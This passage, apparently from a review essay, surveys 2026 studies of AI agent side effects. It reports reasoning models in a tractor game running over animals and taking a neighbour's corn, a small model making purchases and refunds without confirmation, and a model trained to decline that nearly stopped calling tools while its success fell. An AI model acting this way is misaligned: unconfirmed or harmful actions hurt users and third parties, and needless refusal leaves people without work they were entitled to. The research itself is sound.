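The result most relevant to catch-all constraints concerns the word "moral" in the models' instructions. When the experimenters removed this criterion, the six reasoning models with comparable runs all drove over at least 84% of the animals. With it, five of the six drove over less than 6%. But the models took corn from a neighbor's field with or without the criterion, and it made no significant difference to how much they took. Brazilek and colleagues suggest that this is because only the animals were presented as an explicit choice. The program stopped the tractor and named the animal and the price, but never interrupted a theft. The general instruction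 therefore reduced only the harm that the program pointed out. This is a single game, but critics of generic constraints would predict the same pattern.

The instruction was also fragile. Adding four bullet points about operating the tractor to the prompt, none of which mentioned animals, raised Sonnet 5's kill rate from 3% to about 18% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 4% to 39%. A formal limit outside the model doesn't have this weakness, because extra text in a prompt can't change what a verifier accepts.

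### Training agents on what their tools do

Designers could also try to build the caution into the model. *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026) introduces a simulated office in which each tool is declared to only compute something, read data, write data that someone can later correct, or do something irreversible, such as sending an email. A program replays each run against these declarations and fails any run that takes an irreversible step without the user's confirmation.

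They trained small open models on correct examples from this office and tested them in an online shop whose tools the models had never seen. For Qwen3-4B, the main model, success in the shop rose from 74% to 83%. But the number of purchases, cancellations and refunds it made without asking rose from 7 to 24 over 547 tasks. It had learned to use tools efficiently, but had apparently learned to ask first only when tools had the names used in the office.

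Attempts to repair this show how narrow the path is between recklessness and paralysis:

- Writing the declared effects into the tool descriptions, and renaming some of the tools in training, reduced the 24 unconfirmed actions to 19, a drop that could be chance.
- Training on pairs of good and bad actions reduced them to 5, but success was 67%, compared with 84% for a control model that had the same amount of extra training.
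- Training the model to decline when it lacked the right tool led to fewer tool calls overall and yet raised the unconfirmed actions to 42. Kovalenko and Redchych describe this as if "decline" had generalized to "do less".

The last recipe cut the tool calls of a smaller model, Falcon3-3B, from 6.2 per task in the shop to 0.01. Its safety violations fell to zero, which would rank it first if violations were the only measure, but its success rate fell from 35% to 17%. Most of the remaining successes were probably tasks whose right answer was to buy or cancel nothing.

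### How people judge a cleanup

When prevention fails, an agent has to repair the damage, and the repair can do damage of its own. In *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents*, Li, CH-Wang and colleagues (2026) asked people to compare repair plans. Suppose an agent has installed a malicious update. It could kill only the malicious process, restore the whole machine from a backup, or wipe the disk and change every password. The more thorough options are more likely to remove the problem for good, but they also disturb more.

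The 230 raters scored 1,130 pairs of written plans on eight qualities, including side harms, speed, thoroughness and focus (how well a plan keeps to the core problem without overreaching), then chose the better plan in each pair. They tended to prefer fast, focused plans, even when those plans were less thorough. They gave side harms about the same weight in every kind of situation, but the weight they gave to speed and to respect for the user's choices varied.

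This gives some support to a generic preference for small, focused actions. But two people rating the same pair agreed only slightly more often than chance (a Cohen's kappa of 0.15, where 1 is perfect agreement). Li and colleagues attribute this to real differences in values. If so, any single λ or ceiling will seem too permissive to some users and too restrictive to others.

### Harms that the tests can't score

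Each of these tests scores only changes that its designers had prepared to detect. Chen and colleagues check one designated harm per task, and only in the machine's final state, so they would miss a second harm or a file that was briefly public. The office test and the simulated shop come closer to a catch-all because they flag any change outside an authorized set, without anyone having to list the harms. But they can flag only changes to records that exist in the simulation. An agent that replies to the right customer in insulting language passes the office test. HarvestBench counts animals, rocks, bales, corn and fuel, so its score would not reflect soil ruined by a tractor driving over it in the rain.

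The earlier gridworld and SafeLife experiments had the same limitation, so no study yet measures how many unmodeled harms a low-impact constraint prevents, or how much useful work is lost for each harm prevented. An experiment could use a detailed simulator of a dam that includes river temperature and fish. One team would write the constraint from a simplified model that leaves these out. Another team would run the resulting plans in the full simulator and record the number of dead fish and the electricity generated at each setting of the limit. This would measure the trade-off for harms that the first team hadn't considered, but only for those that the simulator's builders had.
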